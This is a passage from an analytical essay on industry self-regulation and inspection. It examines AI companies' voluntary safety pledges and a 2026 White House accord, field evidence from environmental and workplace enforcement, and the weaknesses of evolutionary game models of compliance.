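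King and Lenox set out two competing predictions. Economists expected companies to join for the reputation and skip the effort. Other scholars thought that embarrassment in front of fellow executives, new professional norms and shared technical knowledge could change behaviour without formal penalties. The association held thousands of meetings a year that might have had these effects. But when King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, they found no evidence that the programme sped up environmental improvement. Members improved more slowly, and the researchers concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

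The pledge model predicts that an unpunished pledge has no effect, rather than a harmful one. The slower improvement may be due to what King and Lenox call a "smoke screen", in which outsiders find it harder to put pressure on bad companies because good ones belong to the same programme. Companies with more to hide may also have had more reason to join. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses this problem, drawing on later studies of the programme. Comparing members with non-members can't easily separate the effect of a pledge from differences between the companies that join and those that don't. It also can't show that sanctions alone would have fixed Responsible Care, because the codes were so loose that it was often unclear what would count as a breach.

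The US nuclear industry's association had outsiders check plants, and it twice passed its own assessments to the public regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The punishment came from an agency with legal powers rather than from a competitor or the association.

In response to the research, an industry representative pointed out that Responsible Care had since replaced its old codes with a new management system and now required members to follow a security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). That verification covered security, so it did not necessarily make pollution easier to see. King's own summary, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), reports that effective programmes rely on pressure from non-governmental organisations or the threat of regulation, and that the more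 successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

### What AI companies have done with their pledges

In 2023, leading AI companies began making voluntary commitments to the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight of these commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The average score was 52 percent, and OpenAI had the highest at 83 percent. The average was only 17 percent for securing model weights, the files that contain a trained AI system and that a thief could copy.

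The scores measure what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did. A company could protect its weights well and say little about it, partly because describing the protection might help an attacker. A low score does show that outsiders can't confirm the company kept its promise, and the pledge model depends on someone being able to. But the study can't show whether the commitments changed anything. A company that scored 83 percent might have taken the same steps without them, and the study has no record of how the same companies would have behaved in that case.

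Anthropic's decision to drop a safety pledge bears more directly on whether pledges last. From 2023, the AI developer's Responsible Scaling Policy called for stronger safeguards for more capable models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

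This resembles the reasoning in the race model. Anthropic's original promise did not depend on rivals making the same one, so it lacked the feature that makes pledging attractive in the model. The new policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

The case also shows how easily a company can rewrite its own pledge. Anthropic revised its policy three more times between April and May 2026, according to its list of versions. Revisions can strengthen a policy as well as weaken it, and Anthropic publishes marked-up copies showing the changes. In the model's terms, the company left its pledge openly instead of breaking it in secret, and no institution could penalise it for leaving.

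One company's decision is weak evidence for a general model, especially when the evidence about motives comes from the company itself. Anthropic might have changed its policy because it had come to judge the risks differently or because investors wanted faster progress. The earlier policy may still have been useful, since GovAI notes that frameworks of this kind became a basis for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. A pledge can therefore matter by giving legislators something to copy, but no strategy in the pledge model represents this effect.

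### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up internal controls, work with an independent external auditor and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text allows for these steps to become law later.

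The accord set no penalties or timeline, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing lunch without signing, according to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted the text. A company that helps write its own pledge has a reason to choose promises it can easily keep. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before.

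Deadlines followed in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each of the six companies has until 31 December 2026 to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. Each also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by the same date. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

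Outsiders should find it easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor. But like the Responsible Care codes, these commitments mostly concern procedures, so a company could meet every deadline and still release an unsafe system. The companies also hire the auditors themselves, one of the arrangements that the experimenters in Gujarat replaced.

It is less clear who would punish a breach. A federal task force oversees the accord, and its leaders have warned AI companies that late reporting of incidents and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting. The possibility of later legislation might still work as a threat, as it has in other industries, but its force depends on whether companies believe the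 government would carry it out. On the day of the signing, Trump promised not to support "guardrails" or other restrictions on AI.

As of early December, the first deadline had not passed, so the accord could not yet provide evidence about compliance. Even if all six companies meet it, that will be weak evidence that pledges make AI safer, because hiring an auditor costs a large company almost nothing compared with delaying a major release. Comparing the signatories with Microsoft and Amazon would not settle the question either, because they are only two companies and they chose not to sign. A harder test would come if an auditor found serious problems shortly before a release, while a rival was about to launch a similar system. The company would then have a strong reason to go ahead. If the auditor's findings became public, others could see whether it did and what the government was willing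 to do about it.

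## What field studies of environmental and workplace inspection found

Inspectors have visited factories for decades, so researchers can compare the models' predictions with what firms did when enforcement changed. The basic model predicts that a heavier fine does not change average compliance if the regulator's reward for catching a violation stays the same, that better detection raises average compliance, and that every firm violates once the expected penalty drops below the cost of complying. Most field studies measure how firms respond to regulators but not how regulators respond to firms, which is the half of the game that produces the penalty paradox.

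### Fines on American paper mills

In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied 217 large US pulp and paper mills, using records from 1988 to 1996. Each mill had a permit limiting its discharges of two water pollutants and had to report those discharges monthly. The records contain 423 violations but only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000.

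In the year after a fine, the probability of a violation fell by about 64 percent across all mills in the state. The fined mill improved only slightly more than the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. In the second year the drop was about 27 percent, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. Formal warnings and orders had no detectable effect, and one more inspection reduced violations much less than one more fine.

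Shimshack and Ward attribute the result to the regulator's reputation. Regulators left most violations unpunished, so mills were unsure how willing their own regulator was to act. When it fined any mill in the state, the others learned that it was willing to punish violations.

The finding is compatible with the prediction that fines have no lasting effect, because regulators had little room to inspect less when compliance improved. The law required them to inspect every large mill at least once a year, and monthly reports revealed violations between visits. The statistical analysis also holds inspections constant. These conditions are close to a fixed inspection rate, under which the model also predicts that a higher expected fine increases compliance. The weaker effect in the second year resembles the temporary drop in speeding in Kim and Kim's simulation, but a simpler explanation may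 be that mills learn less from an old fine about what a regulator will do next.

The study provides much less evidence about the size of fines. Shimshack and Ward estimate that a 1 percent larger fine reduces violations by 0.11 percent, so doubling the fine would reduce them by about 7 percent. Even that small effect is uncertain, because their formula gives an average fine almost the same effect as a yes-or-no measure of whether anyone paid a fine. The estimate may therefore mostly reflect the difference between some punishment and none.

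Regulators also issued fines after violations rather than at random, and a state with an unusually bad year would probably have improved even without fines. Shimshack and Ward adjusted for each mill's average record and for differences between states and years, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

These mills responded when another mill was fined, even though there were only 24 fines in nine years. This bears on the earlier warning that rare fines deter poorly when companies copy each other's visible results, because the mills seem to have been influenced more by the one mill that was fined than by the many that weren't.

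### Doubling inspections in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports another experiment with Gujarat's pollution regulator, in which the researchers changed the inspection rate itself. According to a summary of the same name by J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials, the researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting plants to extra inspections and the other 479 to a comparison group. Each plant in the first group got one extra visit at the start of the year and had a 66 percent chance of another in each of the next three quarters.

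The extra visits roughly doubled the inspection rate, but compliance rose only slightly. Plants just above the legal limit moved to just below it, and the rest hardly changed. Nearly all the plants had pollution-control equipment that worked well when they ran it, according to *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, a summary by the same researchers in Microeconomic Insights.

They often didn't run it because the regulator punished only extreme violations. Its punishments could be severe, including temporary closure, but an average plant would have escaped them even if it had been inspected every day. The basic model leaves this out because it assumes that every violation an inspector finds is fined. In the earlier worked example, complying costs 2 and the fine is 8. If the regulator fined only one in ten of the violators it caught, a violator certain to be inspected would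 expect to lose only 0.8, which is less than the cost of complying, so doubling the inspection rate could not change its decision.

The experiment therefore supports the idea that the effects of inspection, detection and punishment multiply, so increasing one achieves little when another is close to zero. It fits less well with a single threshold for a whole industry, because plants near the limit changed their behaviour while others did not. This suggests that each plant has its own threshold, which depends on how much it pollutes and what it would cost to stop.

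Duflo and colleagues also found that letting the regulator choose which plants to inspect was valuable. When it chose, it inspected half of them less than once a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest could receive ten visits. The researchers estimate that these inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They based this estimate on a model fitted to the experiment, because they did not run a trial in which the regulator chose where to send the extra inspections. The direct evidence is consistent with the estimate, since the random visits found many more plants slightly over the limit but no more plants at five or ten times the limit.

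Even so, the regulator knew little about most plants. It judged a year of pollution from a couple of spot checks that lasted about half an hour each. Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions, which agrees with the model's prediction about detection. They also argue that better measurements would let the government replace rare, drastic penalties with milder, more certain ones.

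### Letters and audits in Norway

A smaller experiment came closer to testing what happens when a regulator announces more inspections. In 2007 the Norwegian environmental agency began to enforce rules on hazardous substances in imported goods such as toys and electronics, which it had mostly ignored until then. The agency knew little about the 1,975 importers, so it chose at random which ones to audit. Telle (2012, *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*) analysed the 534 audits that followed over three years. In 114 of them an official visited the firm and filled in a form, and in the other 420 the firm filled in the same form itself.

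The agency also sent some randomly chosen firms a letter before the audits began. In the letter, the agency said it would audit more importers and reminded the firms that it could report serious violations to the police. The table shows the share of audits that found at least one violation.

| Comparison | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Official visit or self-audit | 54% (visit) | 30% (self-audit) |
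| Audit in the previous year or none | 26% (audit) | 41% (none) |
| Letter announcing more audits or no letter | 41% (letter) | 33% (no letter) |

Firms that received the letter did worse than the others in the table, but the difference is not statistically significant, and it shrinks to 2 percentage points after adjusting for the type of firm and the year. The experiment had too few audits to rule out a benefit of up to about 10 points.

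By contrast, an actual audit greatly reduced a firm's violations in the next year, by 28 points for a visit and 12 points for a self-audit.

Telle's explanation is that the agency normally began with a warning and punished only firms that failed to respond. A firm could therefore ignore the rules until it was caught, then comply without being fined. In the model's terms, the fine for a first detected violation was zero, so raising the chance of an audit did not raise the expected fine. Once warned, a firm faced a real threat of punishment. Another possible explanation for the effect of audits is that firms learned what the rules required, which made complying easier. If so, an agency might get part of the benefit from training alone.

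This result does not contradict the earlier calculation, in which an announced inspection rate of 26 percent made every developer comply, because the letter stated no rate and the real one was low. The agency audited about 9 percent of importers a year and visited about 2 percent. At a 9 percent chance of detection, a fine has to be more than 11 times the compliance cost to deter anyone, even if the agency fines violators without warning them first. The experiment shows that a vague threat backed by few audits did little, but announcing a high rate with guaranteed fines remains untested.

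### Workplace inspections and press releases

Studies of workplace safety can count injuries, which are much closer to what the public wants to prevent than rule violations are. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California's safety agency had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower costs for compensating injured workers. The researchers found no loss of jobs or sales.

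This result supports the general claim that inspections matter, but it doesn't show whether they work through the threat of a fine, as the basic model predicts, or in some other way. An inspector who points out a missing guard on a machine can prevent an injury even if the firm never worries about another visit.

Random inspections worked better in California than in Gujarat, perhaps because the two studies measured different changes. The California study compared one more inspection with none, while Gujarat's regulator was already visiting many of the plants. A firm may also learn more from a first inspection than from a second. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, which studies the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), reports that random inspections reduced serious injuries by 9 percent over the following five years. It estimates that OSHA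 could have prevented 66 percent more injuries at the inspected sites, at no extra cost, by choosing the workplaces where a visit would help most. Like the Gujarat estimate, the 66 percent figure comes from simulating a policy that nobody has tried.

Publicity can reach many more firms than an inspector can. From 2009, OSHA issued press releases about serious violators. According to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*, the releases covered fines of at least $40,000 and went to local media and the trade press. Workplaces fined just above that cutoff are probably much like those fined just below it, except for the publicity. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this difference to estimate how a press release affected other workplaces. After a press release, they complied better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement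 in compliance.

In the model's terms, publicity raises the penalty F without changing the law. Johnson's result is evidence against the simplest reading of the penalty paradox, in which firms do not respond to a heavier penalty. Like the paper mill evidence, it doesn't show what would happen if OSHA later cut its inspections because violations had become rare.

The evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid costly responses from their workers. Publicity is therefore less useful where workers have little bargaining power or never hear the news. The American Economic Association notes that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers might reduce its effect.

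### Reported and measured pollution

A firm facing stricter enforcement can reduce its pollution or misreport it. Firms in the basic model cannot misreport, so compliance there always means real compliance.

Chinese coal power plants have instruments in their chimneys that continuously record sulphur dioxide. Plants had to meet tighter standards from July 2014. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) found that the recorded concentrations fell by 13.9 percent after the deadline. In satellite measurements, the decline was on average only about half as large.

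That gap doesn't prove that half the improvement was false, because a satellite measures the air above a whole area, including sulphur dioxide from other sources. But Karplus and colleagues found that the two kinds of data agreed less where the standards had tightened most. According to MIT Energy Initiative's *Tracking emissions in China*, the new limit was 50 milligrams per cubic metre in three major regions and 200 elsewhere. A tougher limit makes real compliance more expensive but doesn't make faking it harder, so misreporting would produce this pattern.

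The gap between self-audits and official visits in Norway means that firms missed or concealed more than four in ten of the cases officials would have found. Some firms may have been unaware of the rules rather than dishonest. Paying outside auditors doesn't necessarily help either, as Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat.

Self-reports seem to have been more reliable at the American paper mills. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported higher pollution when an inspector was present, and found no significant difference. Employees may have reported honestly because they could go to prison for deliberately filing a false report, whereas the company paid the fine for exceeding a limit. But the test would miss a mill that cut its pollution during a visit.

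This matters for judging the model's prediction about detection, because reported violations may rise after a reform that improves detection, even if firms behave no worse, and may fall only because firms have learned to hide violations better.

### Why firms comply when penalties are small

*Regulatory dealing revisiting the Harrington paradox* summarises a long-standing puzzle about enforcement in the United States, which economists named after a 1988 article by Winston Harrington. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursues the violations it observes, and the violators it does pursue can expect a penalty that is small compared with the cost of complying. Yet firms comply a significant part of the time. This contradicts the model's all-or-nothing threshold, under which every firm should violate when penalties are that low.

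Harrington's answer was that regulators treat firms differently depending on their past compliance. A firm caught violating moves into a group that faces more inspections and larger penalties, and it can return to the ordinary group after an inspection finds it complying. The firm therefore has a reason to comply beyond avoiding the current fine.

Suppose that complying costs a firm 2 a month and that the law caps the fine at 5. Each month, an ordinary firm has a 10 percent chance of being inspected, about the rate at which regulators visited the paper mills. The regulator only warns ordinary firms it catches violating, but it puts them on a watch list. Firms on the list have a 30 percent chance of being inspected each month and are fined 5 if caught violating. They leave the list when an inspection finds them complying.

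A firm on the list expects to lose 1.5 a month if it violates and 2 if it complies. A firm that considered only the current month would therefore violate, and it would stay on the list forever, losing 1.5 every month. A firm that looks ahead complies whenever it is on the list and violates otherwise, because it then spends only a quarter of its time on the list and its average cost is 0.5 a month.

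Compliance is then 25 percent, and the regulator inspects an average of 15 percent of firms a month. If it spread those inspections evenly, a violator would expect to lose 0.75 and no firm would comply. The regulator can raise compliance further by making the list harder to leave. If it releases only one in eight of the firms it finds complying, firms spend 73 percent of their time on the list and still prefer to comply there. This works only if firms are patient, because the average stay on the list is now more than two years.

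The basic evolutionary model can't produce this effect because its firms have no compliance record, so being caught and fined doesn't change how closely regulators watch a firm afterwards. Adding a record would mean tracking at least two groups of firms, and firms would need some way to learn that complying now benefits them later. If they copied competitors with higher current profits, they would learn the opposite, since a firm on the list that violates usually looks better off that month than one that complies.

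Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested Harrington's idea in the laboratory. Inspection results moved participants between two groups with different inspection probabilities and fines. Compliance changed less sharply than the theory predicts, and a simple model of bounded rationality explained the difference. The participants in Leipzig similarly responded to incentives without switching all at once.

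Other economists doubt parts of the explanation or the puzzle itself. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, points out that Harrington's results depend heavily on the assumptions that firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. *Regulatory dealing revisiting the Harrington paradox* proposes instead that an agency tolerates violations in some places in exchange for better compliance in others. Nyborg and Telle (2004), in *A dissolving paradox*, found that the paradox disappeared from Norwegian enforcement data when they separated minor violations from serious ones. The agency was lax about minor violations, which were common, but firms faced a credible threat of punishment for serious ones, which were rarer. Both patterns are consistent with the ordinary threshold, so averaging over all violations can create the appearance of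 a paradox where none exists.

*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) gives the most detailed estimate of the value of escalation. The EPA designates some plants as high-priority violators and treats them more severely. The paper models when plants decide to invest in cleaner equipment, and estimates the burden that investment, fines and the designation place on them. In simulations where enforcement ignored a plant's history, pollution damages rose by 164 percent when fines stayed the same. Fines had to rise by 519 percent to keep damages constant.

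These very large effects support Harrington's central claim that a given amount of punishment deters more when it depends on past behaviour. But the simulated plants plan their investments ahead, and Cason and Gangadharan's participants planned ahead imperfectly. If real managers are as short-sighted as those participants, the benefit would probably be smaller.

### From factories to AI developers

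The finding that seems most likely to apply to AI is that inspections do little unless violations are penalized. In Gujarat and Norway, a higher chance of inspection achieved little because most violations that inspectors found led to no penalty. An AI regulator that can examine every model but only issues warnings would give developers the same reason to delay compliance until it finds a violation. This argument doesn't depend on the number of developers or on exactly what the inspector measures.

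Developers would also notice a penalty on a competitor. Paper mills responded to fines on other mills in the same state, and the few companies that build the most advanced AI systems watch each other much more closely. How developers would respond to inspections is less certain. *When and why do plants comply?* (2005), a study of air pollution from 116 mills, found that plants owned by larger firms responded less to inspections but more to other enforcement actions. Publicity might work well on AI companies because they compete for skilled staff, who can leave if they dislike what they read. But the employers in Johnson's study had endangered their own workers, while unsafe AI may mainly endanger people outside the company.

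Escalating scrutiny is harder to apply to AI developers. Harrington's scheme saves money by inspecting firms with good records less often, which matters when a regulator oversees thousands of plants. A regulator with five developers could examine all of them, and might not want to relax its checks on any system that could do great harm. It could still escalate by, for example, requiring a developer with a poor record to get approval before each release. In a race, the delay might be a heavier penalty than a fine.

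The largest difference is in what researchers can measure. Shimshack and Ward had almost 33,000 monthly observations of two pollutants, each with a limit set by permit. A researcher studying AI companies would have a few dozen releases a year and no agreed unit of safety. An experiment needs about 150 firms in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in violations from 41 to 26 percent, the drop Telle found. With five developers, counting each release as a separate case would not solve this, because releases from the same company have the same managers and safety policy. There would also be no unaffected comparison group, because if one developer were inspected or fined, the other four would hear about it almost immediately.

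Researchers studying AI would also struggle to observe harm directly. Workplace injuries are common enough for a comparison of 818 workplaces to detect a 9 percent change, but a serious AI disaster may happen rarely or never during a study. Researchers would have to rely on safety tests, and experts disagree about which tests predict harm. Satellites can measure pollution from a Chinese power plant without the owner's permission, but an outside evaluator usually needs the developer to provide access to an AI system.

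When a regulator can't measure safety, it may instead require procedures, such as a safety team, a written policy or an external audit. Gujarat similarly required plants to install pollution-control equipment. Most plants complied, but many left the equipment switched off.

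## Where the models' numbers come from

To run a simulation, a modeller needs a number for every cost, fine and reward. In most of the models described so far, the modellers chose these numbers themselves. Chu, Bian and Yang (2022), in *Air Pollution Regulations in China*, observe that simulations in environmental studies almost always test how the result responds to a few changes in such numbers, and mainly illustrate what the researchers have already derived.

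### Five models and their inputs

In *Evolutionary game analysis of environmental pollution control under the government regulation*, Zhou, Wang and Tang (2022) model sewage companies, the government and members of the public who can report pollution. They say the values in their model come from two statistical yearbooks and data from one company in Zhejiang province, but they don't say which value came from which source, and they give no units. They mention that an informant who reported the company received 10,000 yuan, while the reward for the public in their model is 4.1.

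Zhang, Qin and Xu (2022), in *Environmental Regulation, Greenwashing Behaviour, and Green Governance of High-Pollution Enterprises in China*, study companies that pretend to be green and certifiers that may take bribes to help them. They picked two sets of 12 values and chose each set to satisfy the conditions of one of their theorems. By contrast, Polyak and Zdyrski (2026), in *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?*, fitted their model of the US drug industry to data.

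The table compares these three models with the pollution model by Shi and colleagues and the AI model by Alalawi and colleagues.

| Model | Numbers needed | Taken from data | What the researchers varied | Prediction checked against new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, sewage | 13, of which 3 cancel out | Unclear | Ten numbers, one at a time | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, greenwashing | 12 | None | Eight numbers, one at a time, and the starting shares | No |
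| Shi and colleagues, industrial pollution | 7 | None | Mainly three numbers, one at a time | No |
| Polyak and Zdyrski, medicines | 8, plus a measure of red tape | All 8 fitted, but 4 ended on a limit | Each number alone, and six pairs | No |
| Alalawi and colleagues, AI | 9 | None | Mainly the catch reward, the inspection cost and the harm from unsafe AI | No |

These five examples are not a random sample, so they can't show how common each practice is. An abstract can also make the evidence seem stronger than the full article does. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in the abstract of *Tripartite Coordinated Governance Evolutionary Game and System Simulation Study* that real-world data support their theory of pollution control in China's Pearl River Basin, but in their discussion they list testing the theory with such data as the next step for research.

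### Four activities called validation

Researchers use "validation" for at least four activities: checking the algebra, simulating equations they have already solved, calibrating a model to a known case, and predicting data they did not use to build the model. Only calibration and prediction compare the model with real-world data.

The algebra is still worth checking because published equations contain errors. In the model by Zhou and colleagues, a polluting company pays if the public reports it or the government supervises strictly. When half the public report and half of governments are strict, the chance that at least one of them acts is 75 percent. The equation for companies uses 12.5 percent because it multiplies two terms that should be added. At the model's starting values, complying should be worth about 101 more than violating, but the error makes it worth about 6 less, so compliance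 falls at the start when it should rise.

A simulation can't reveal such an error if it uses the same equation. Zhou and colleagues wrote that the agreement between their simulation and their analysis "proves the rationality and reliability of this conclusion again". Zhang and colleagues similarly describe their stability analysis as "validated by assigning numerical values". Such simulations can catch programming mistakes and show the path between its start and end. Polyak and Zdyrski carefully use them this way in a section called "Model Validation", which compares long simulations with their formulas.

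Calibration can show that a model matches known data. Fernández Domingos and Han, for example, fitted their race model to all three groups of players. But a model with enough adjustable numbers can match many different datasets. To test a model's predictions, researchers have to estimate its numbers from part of the data, forecast the rest, and compare the forecast with a simple alternative, such as assuming that next year will be like this year.

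Shi and colleagues take a middle approach, which they call qualitative validation. They point out that their model's cycles resemble the real enforcement campaigns mentioned earlier, but accidents could also explain those campaigns.

### An increase from 0.2 to 0.167

Shi and colleagues report in their abstract that combining two policies increased the share of local governments that enforce environmental rules "from 0.2 to 0.167", which is a decrease. The body of the article repeats 0.167 and describes it as a better value.

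In this model, local governments take the place of firms, and the central government supervises them. The printed equations, solved with the stated values, give 88 percent enforcement and have the central government supervising 60 percent of the time. The 0.167 figure may be the share of local governments that don't enforce, because that share averages exactly one sixth when only one of the two policies is in place.

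The 0.2 is also the wrong baseline because it is only the starting share the researchers picked. Without either policy, enforcement in their model averages 67 percent, so the fair comparison is between 67 and 88 percent. Most of the gain comes from a policy that makes the central government bear a loss when it fails to supervise. With the researchers' values, that loss works like doubling the reward for a catch from 3 to 6.

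Shi and colleagues also wrongly argue that the new policies do not move any rest point, so they see no need to repeat their stability analysis. In one of their own simulations, the other policy alone moves enforcement to 86 percent.

### A model fitted to the drug industry

Polyak and Zdyrski made the most serious attempt of the five to connect a model with data. Their model has three populations: drug companies, regulators, and members of the public who scrutinise the companies. For every second year from 2010 to 2024, they built an index of each population's behaviour from records such as recalls, warning letters and inspections. They built a fourth index for "friction", the red tape that makes complying more expensive. They then used a computer search to find the eight payoffs that best reproduced the first three indices. They state where each type of number came from, publish their data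 and code, and acknowledge that eight dates are very few for estimating eight payoffs.

The fitted model explains 95 percent of the variation in the regulator index, 98 percent in the public index, and 68 percent in compliance. It misses a rise in compliance between 2012 and 2018, partly because the researchers gave more weight to later years.

Four of the eight payoffs ended at the edge of the range the computer was allowed to search, including the inspection cost k, at its lower limit of 0.1, and the catch reward R, at its upper limit of 1. When friction is low, average compliance in this model is 1 − k/R, as in the basic inspection game with perfect detection. The model's average of 90 percent compliance therefore comes from limits that the researchers set, and wider limits might have given a different figure.

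The researchers scaled each measure in the compliance index so that its lowest value in the period counts as 0 and its highest as 1. The index value of 0.25 for 2024 therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of companies complied. Warning letters also lower the index, so compliance can appear to fall when a regulator inspects more.

In the fitted model, compliance collapses once friction exceeds about 0.81. The friction index passed that level between 2018 and 2020, and the compliance index then fell steeply. The researchers used that fall to estimate the threshold, so it doesn't count as a successful prediction. Friction, regulatory activity and public scrutiny also rose almost together, so data from only eight dates can't show which of them, if any, caused the fall. Polyak and Zdyrski suggest that burdensome safety testing could push AI companies into violating rules in the same way, but their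 data on drug companies can't show how much testing would be too much.

They also found that companies that spend little on research have paid larger penalties relative to their revenue. This finding doesn't test the fitted equations, because research spending doesn't appear in them. A better test would be to fit the model to the years up to 2018 and predict the last three observations. Another would be to keep the indices up to date and compare them with the fitted model, in which compliance falls to about 0.01 by 2030 if friction stays at its 2024 level. The researchers don't present this figure as a forecast.

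### Why changing one number at a time misleads

Most of these studies change one number and hold the others fixed. This gives a fair picture when results change smoothly, but near a threshold it can exaggerate the danger or miss it, because the threshold depends on several numbers at once.

The drug model shows both problems. With the fitted values, compliance persists as long as the subsidy for complying plus the fine for violating is larger than the cube of friction. Their sum is about 0.529. Polyak and Zdyrski ran their tests at the average friction of 0.7975, whose cube is 0.507, so the industry was barely above the threshold for compliance. Cutting either the subsidy or the fine by 20 percent ended compliance, as did raising friction by 20 percent. The opposite changes raised average compliance by only 3 to 5 percentage points. The researchers explain that the effects were this uneven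 because the tests were run so close to the threshold. At the 2010 friction of 0.60, whose cube is 0.216, none of these changes would end compliance.

Compliance survives a 5 percent cut in either the subsidy or the fine alone, but it collapses if both are cut by 5 percent. A test that changes only one value at a time can miss this.

Zhang and colleagues missed a bad outcome because they tested changes one at a time. In their model, a state in which all companies greenwash and all certifiers take bribes can last only if incentives are too weak for both groups. The researchers set the environmental tax, the fine on companies and the fine on certifiers to zero, each in a separate run. No single change makes the incentives too weak for both groups, but setting all three to zero together does.

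Some researchers vary two or more numbers at once. Chu and colleagues set out to test inspections, transfer payments and environmental taxes both separately and in combination. Polyak and Zdyrski mapped six pairs of numbers, varying each number from 0 to 1.5. Compliance persists on 18 percent of one map and 98 percent of another. These percentages depend heavily on the ranges, so a modeller needs a reason for choosing a particular range.

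### Changing all the numbers together

A modeller can vary all the numbers at once by giving each one a range, drawing many random combinations and counting how many lead to each outcome. The basic inspection game is simple enough that we can calculate each outcome's share exactly.

The earlier worked example used c = 2, F = 8, k = 1, R = 4 and d = 1. Suppose we know the costs, the fine and the catch reward only to within a factor of three. The compliance cost could then be anywhere from 0.67 to 6, and the fine from 2.7 to 24. Suppose also that the detection probability could be anywhere from one third to 1. We treat equal ratios as equally likely, so the compliance cost is as likely to be between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4.

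If we change one number at a time, compliance never falls below 25 percent. It reaches that minimum when the inspection cost is at the top of its range, or when the catch reward or the detection probability is at the bottom. Changing all five numbers together gives very different results.

| Equilibrium outcome | Share of combinations |
|---|---|
| No regulator inspects and every developer violates | 20% |
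| Every regulator inspects and every developer violates | 15% |
| Some developers comply, but fewer than half | 19% |
| Between half and three quarters comply | 21% |
| More than three quarters comply | 24% |

More than a third of the combinations lead to no compliance. The starting values gave 75 percent compliance, and only about a quarter of the combinations do better, partly because the starting values already assume perfect detection, which other combinations can only match or lower.

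Better information would narrow these results. If we knew the costs, fine and reward to within a factor of two, and knew that inspections catch at least half of all violations, compliance would disappear in only 8 percent of combinations. Even if we learned only the share of violations that inspections catch, and kept the original ranges for the other four numbers, the results could change a lot. Compliance disappears in 13 percent of combinations if inspections catch every violation and in 61 percent if they catch a third.

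These percentages don't estimate the chance that a real law will fail, because the ranges are invented and the calculation treats the five numbers as unrelated, although the catch reward may rise with the fine. The exercise is more useful for showing which conclusions depend on the numbers chosen. Whether most developers comply depends on them, since most do in fewer than half of the combinations. But in every combination, a higher catch reward either raises equilibrium compliance or leaves it unchanged.

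### Why data can't settle all five numbers

Even good data on behaviour would leave much of the model undetermined. Suppose researchers follow an industry for decades and find that, on average, 75 percent of developers comply and 25 percent of regulators inspect. In the basic model, c/(d·F) and k/(d·R) would then both be one quarter, but many combinations of the five numbers give those ratios.

For example, inspections might catch every violation (d = 1), with a fine F of 8 and a catch reward R of 4, or they might catch half of all violations (d = 0.5), with a fine of 16 and a catch reward of 8. Compliance and inspection follow the same path over time in both cases, because d appears in the equations only when multiplied by F or R. If better testing tools allowed inspections to catch every violation, nothing would change in the first case, but in the second, equilibrium compliance would rise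 to 87.5 percent and inspection would fall to 12.5 percent. Two models that fit past data equally well can therefore imply different decisions about whether to spend money on better tests.

The models' timescales have a similar problem. Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the equilibrium unchanged but makes everything happen ten times as fast. *Developing a Dynamic Supervision Mechanism to Improve Construction Safety Investment Supervision Efficiency* reports that penalties rising with violations would stabilise safety investment on Chinese building sites after about 10 to 15 years, and that also linking them to the inspection rate would persuade nearly all contractors to invest enough within 1 to 2 years. The equations contain no separate number for how quickly contractors and officials react, so expressing the same costs and fines in a unit of money one tenth as large would turn 10 to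 15 years into 1 to 1.5 years.

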